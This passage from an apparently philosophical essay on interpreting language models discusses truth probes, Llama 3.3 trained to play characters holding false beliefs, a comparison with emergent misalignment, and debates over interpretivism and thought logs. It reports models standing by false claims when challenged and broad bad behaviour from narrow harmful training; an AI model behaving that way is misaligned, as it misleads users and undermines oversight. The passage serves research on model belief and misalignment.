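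When Llama 3.3 was only given a written instruction to play a character, it identified itself as that character every time, but its internal scores changed little. The researchers also trained some versions of the model on 300 answers in character, and gave others more intensive character training that also included descriptions of themselves as the character. For comparison, they used a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model behave badly much more widely.

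| Version of Llama 3.3 | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The figure of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people responsible for them. The misaligned model's other two figures cover all the kinds of claim that the researchers tested.)

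The results for instructions and for simple training on answers fit the idea that the model is acting. The other results are harder to interpret. When challenged, the model with character training stood by its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, but its internal scores moved less than half as far. This behaviour suggests that it believes its claims at least as firmly as the misaligned model does, but the probe scores don't support that. A good actor also stays in character when challenged, so the behavioural test doesn't show whether the model believes its claims or is acting.

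The probe doesn't settle the question either because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, it may measure coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief. Their own results strengthen this worry. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average after the model was trained on answers in character, only 0.05 higher than before. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 when the model had no character to play, well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe may respond partly to whether people have ever asserted a statement, or statements about the aether may just differ from the simpler ones used to train it.

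Sometimes a model may have no belief to find. Chalmers suggests that a model probably has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however we word the question. If the answer changes with the wording, the model may make different judgements at different times without having a stable belief. People can also lack a stable belief, as when someone says she trusts her brother but counts the money after he visits.

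### Does interpretivism attribute too much?

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism makes it too easy to have a mind. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to find all the dust in the flat, but that isn't what is happening inside it. Words like "believe" and "want" also suggest that a machine has the kinds of psychological states animals have.

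Chalmers proposes speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which help explain behaviour without implying that a system has a mind. In his paper on thought logging, he allows that a thermostat has attitudes in a very general sense, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that the room be at 70. DeVita finds quasi-beliefs hollow and wants to describe models without psychological words. DeVita replaces belief, for example, with a relation between a query, the information it calls up, and an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

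This change of vocabulary may prevent some confusion, but someone still has to interpret the system by determining which information a query is about and what would make it correct. That is the same problem as finding the truth condition of a belief. The problem can be easy when the system is as simple as a thermostat. We know what a thermostat's reading is about because we know what changes it and what it switches on, whether or not we call the reading a belief.

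### Is the log a translation?

Chalmers takes from Lewis a possible form for entries in a thought log. Each entry specifies a belief or desire by means of a sentence, either in our language or in the system's. For the Othello network, an entry might be:

- At move 12, the network believes the proposition that "There is a black disc on e4" expresses in English.

This entry mentions an English sentence. By Church's test, a French version would have to keep that sentence, so Claire could read the French version and know it was true without knowing what the network believed. To that extent, the log is a translation. We can avoid this by using the sentence and writing that the network believes that there is a black disc on e4.

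In either form, the researchers chose the entry's words because the state normally occurs when there is a black disc on e4 and leads to moves that suit a black disc there. This is not the kind of evidence that supports a translation manual. A French or Chinese researcher could check both facts against a board. By contrast, a verbalizer could be rewarded for any words from which its partner could rebuild the activation.

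A truth probe depends much more on translation. Its score indicates at most that the model takes the sentence "The aether transmits light waves" to be true. A researcher who writes that the model believes the aether transmits light waves has removed the quotation marks, which assumes that the model understands the sentence as she does. The scores can't confirm that assumption. Quine's proxy functions gave "Pip is white" a new subject without changing its truth value, so they wouldn't change which sentences should score as true.

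The "I" in the chess program's log causes the same problem for disquotation as "Sono stanca" did. Lewis's form avoids this problem by adding the context in which the sentence expresses the proposition, but the reader still has to know that "I" refers to the chess program.

The evidence can also be too coarse to decide between two English descriptions of a state. "There is a black disc on e4" and "There is a disc on e4 that isn't white" are true in exactly the same positions and call for the same moves, so either works for predicting the network's next move. To choose between them, researchers would have to look for separate states for "not" and "white" that combine to produce the state about e4.
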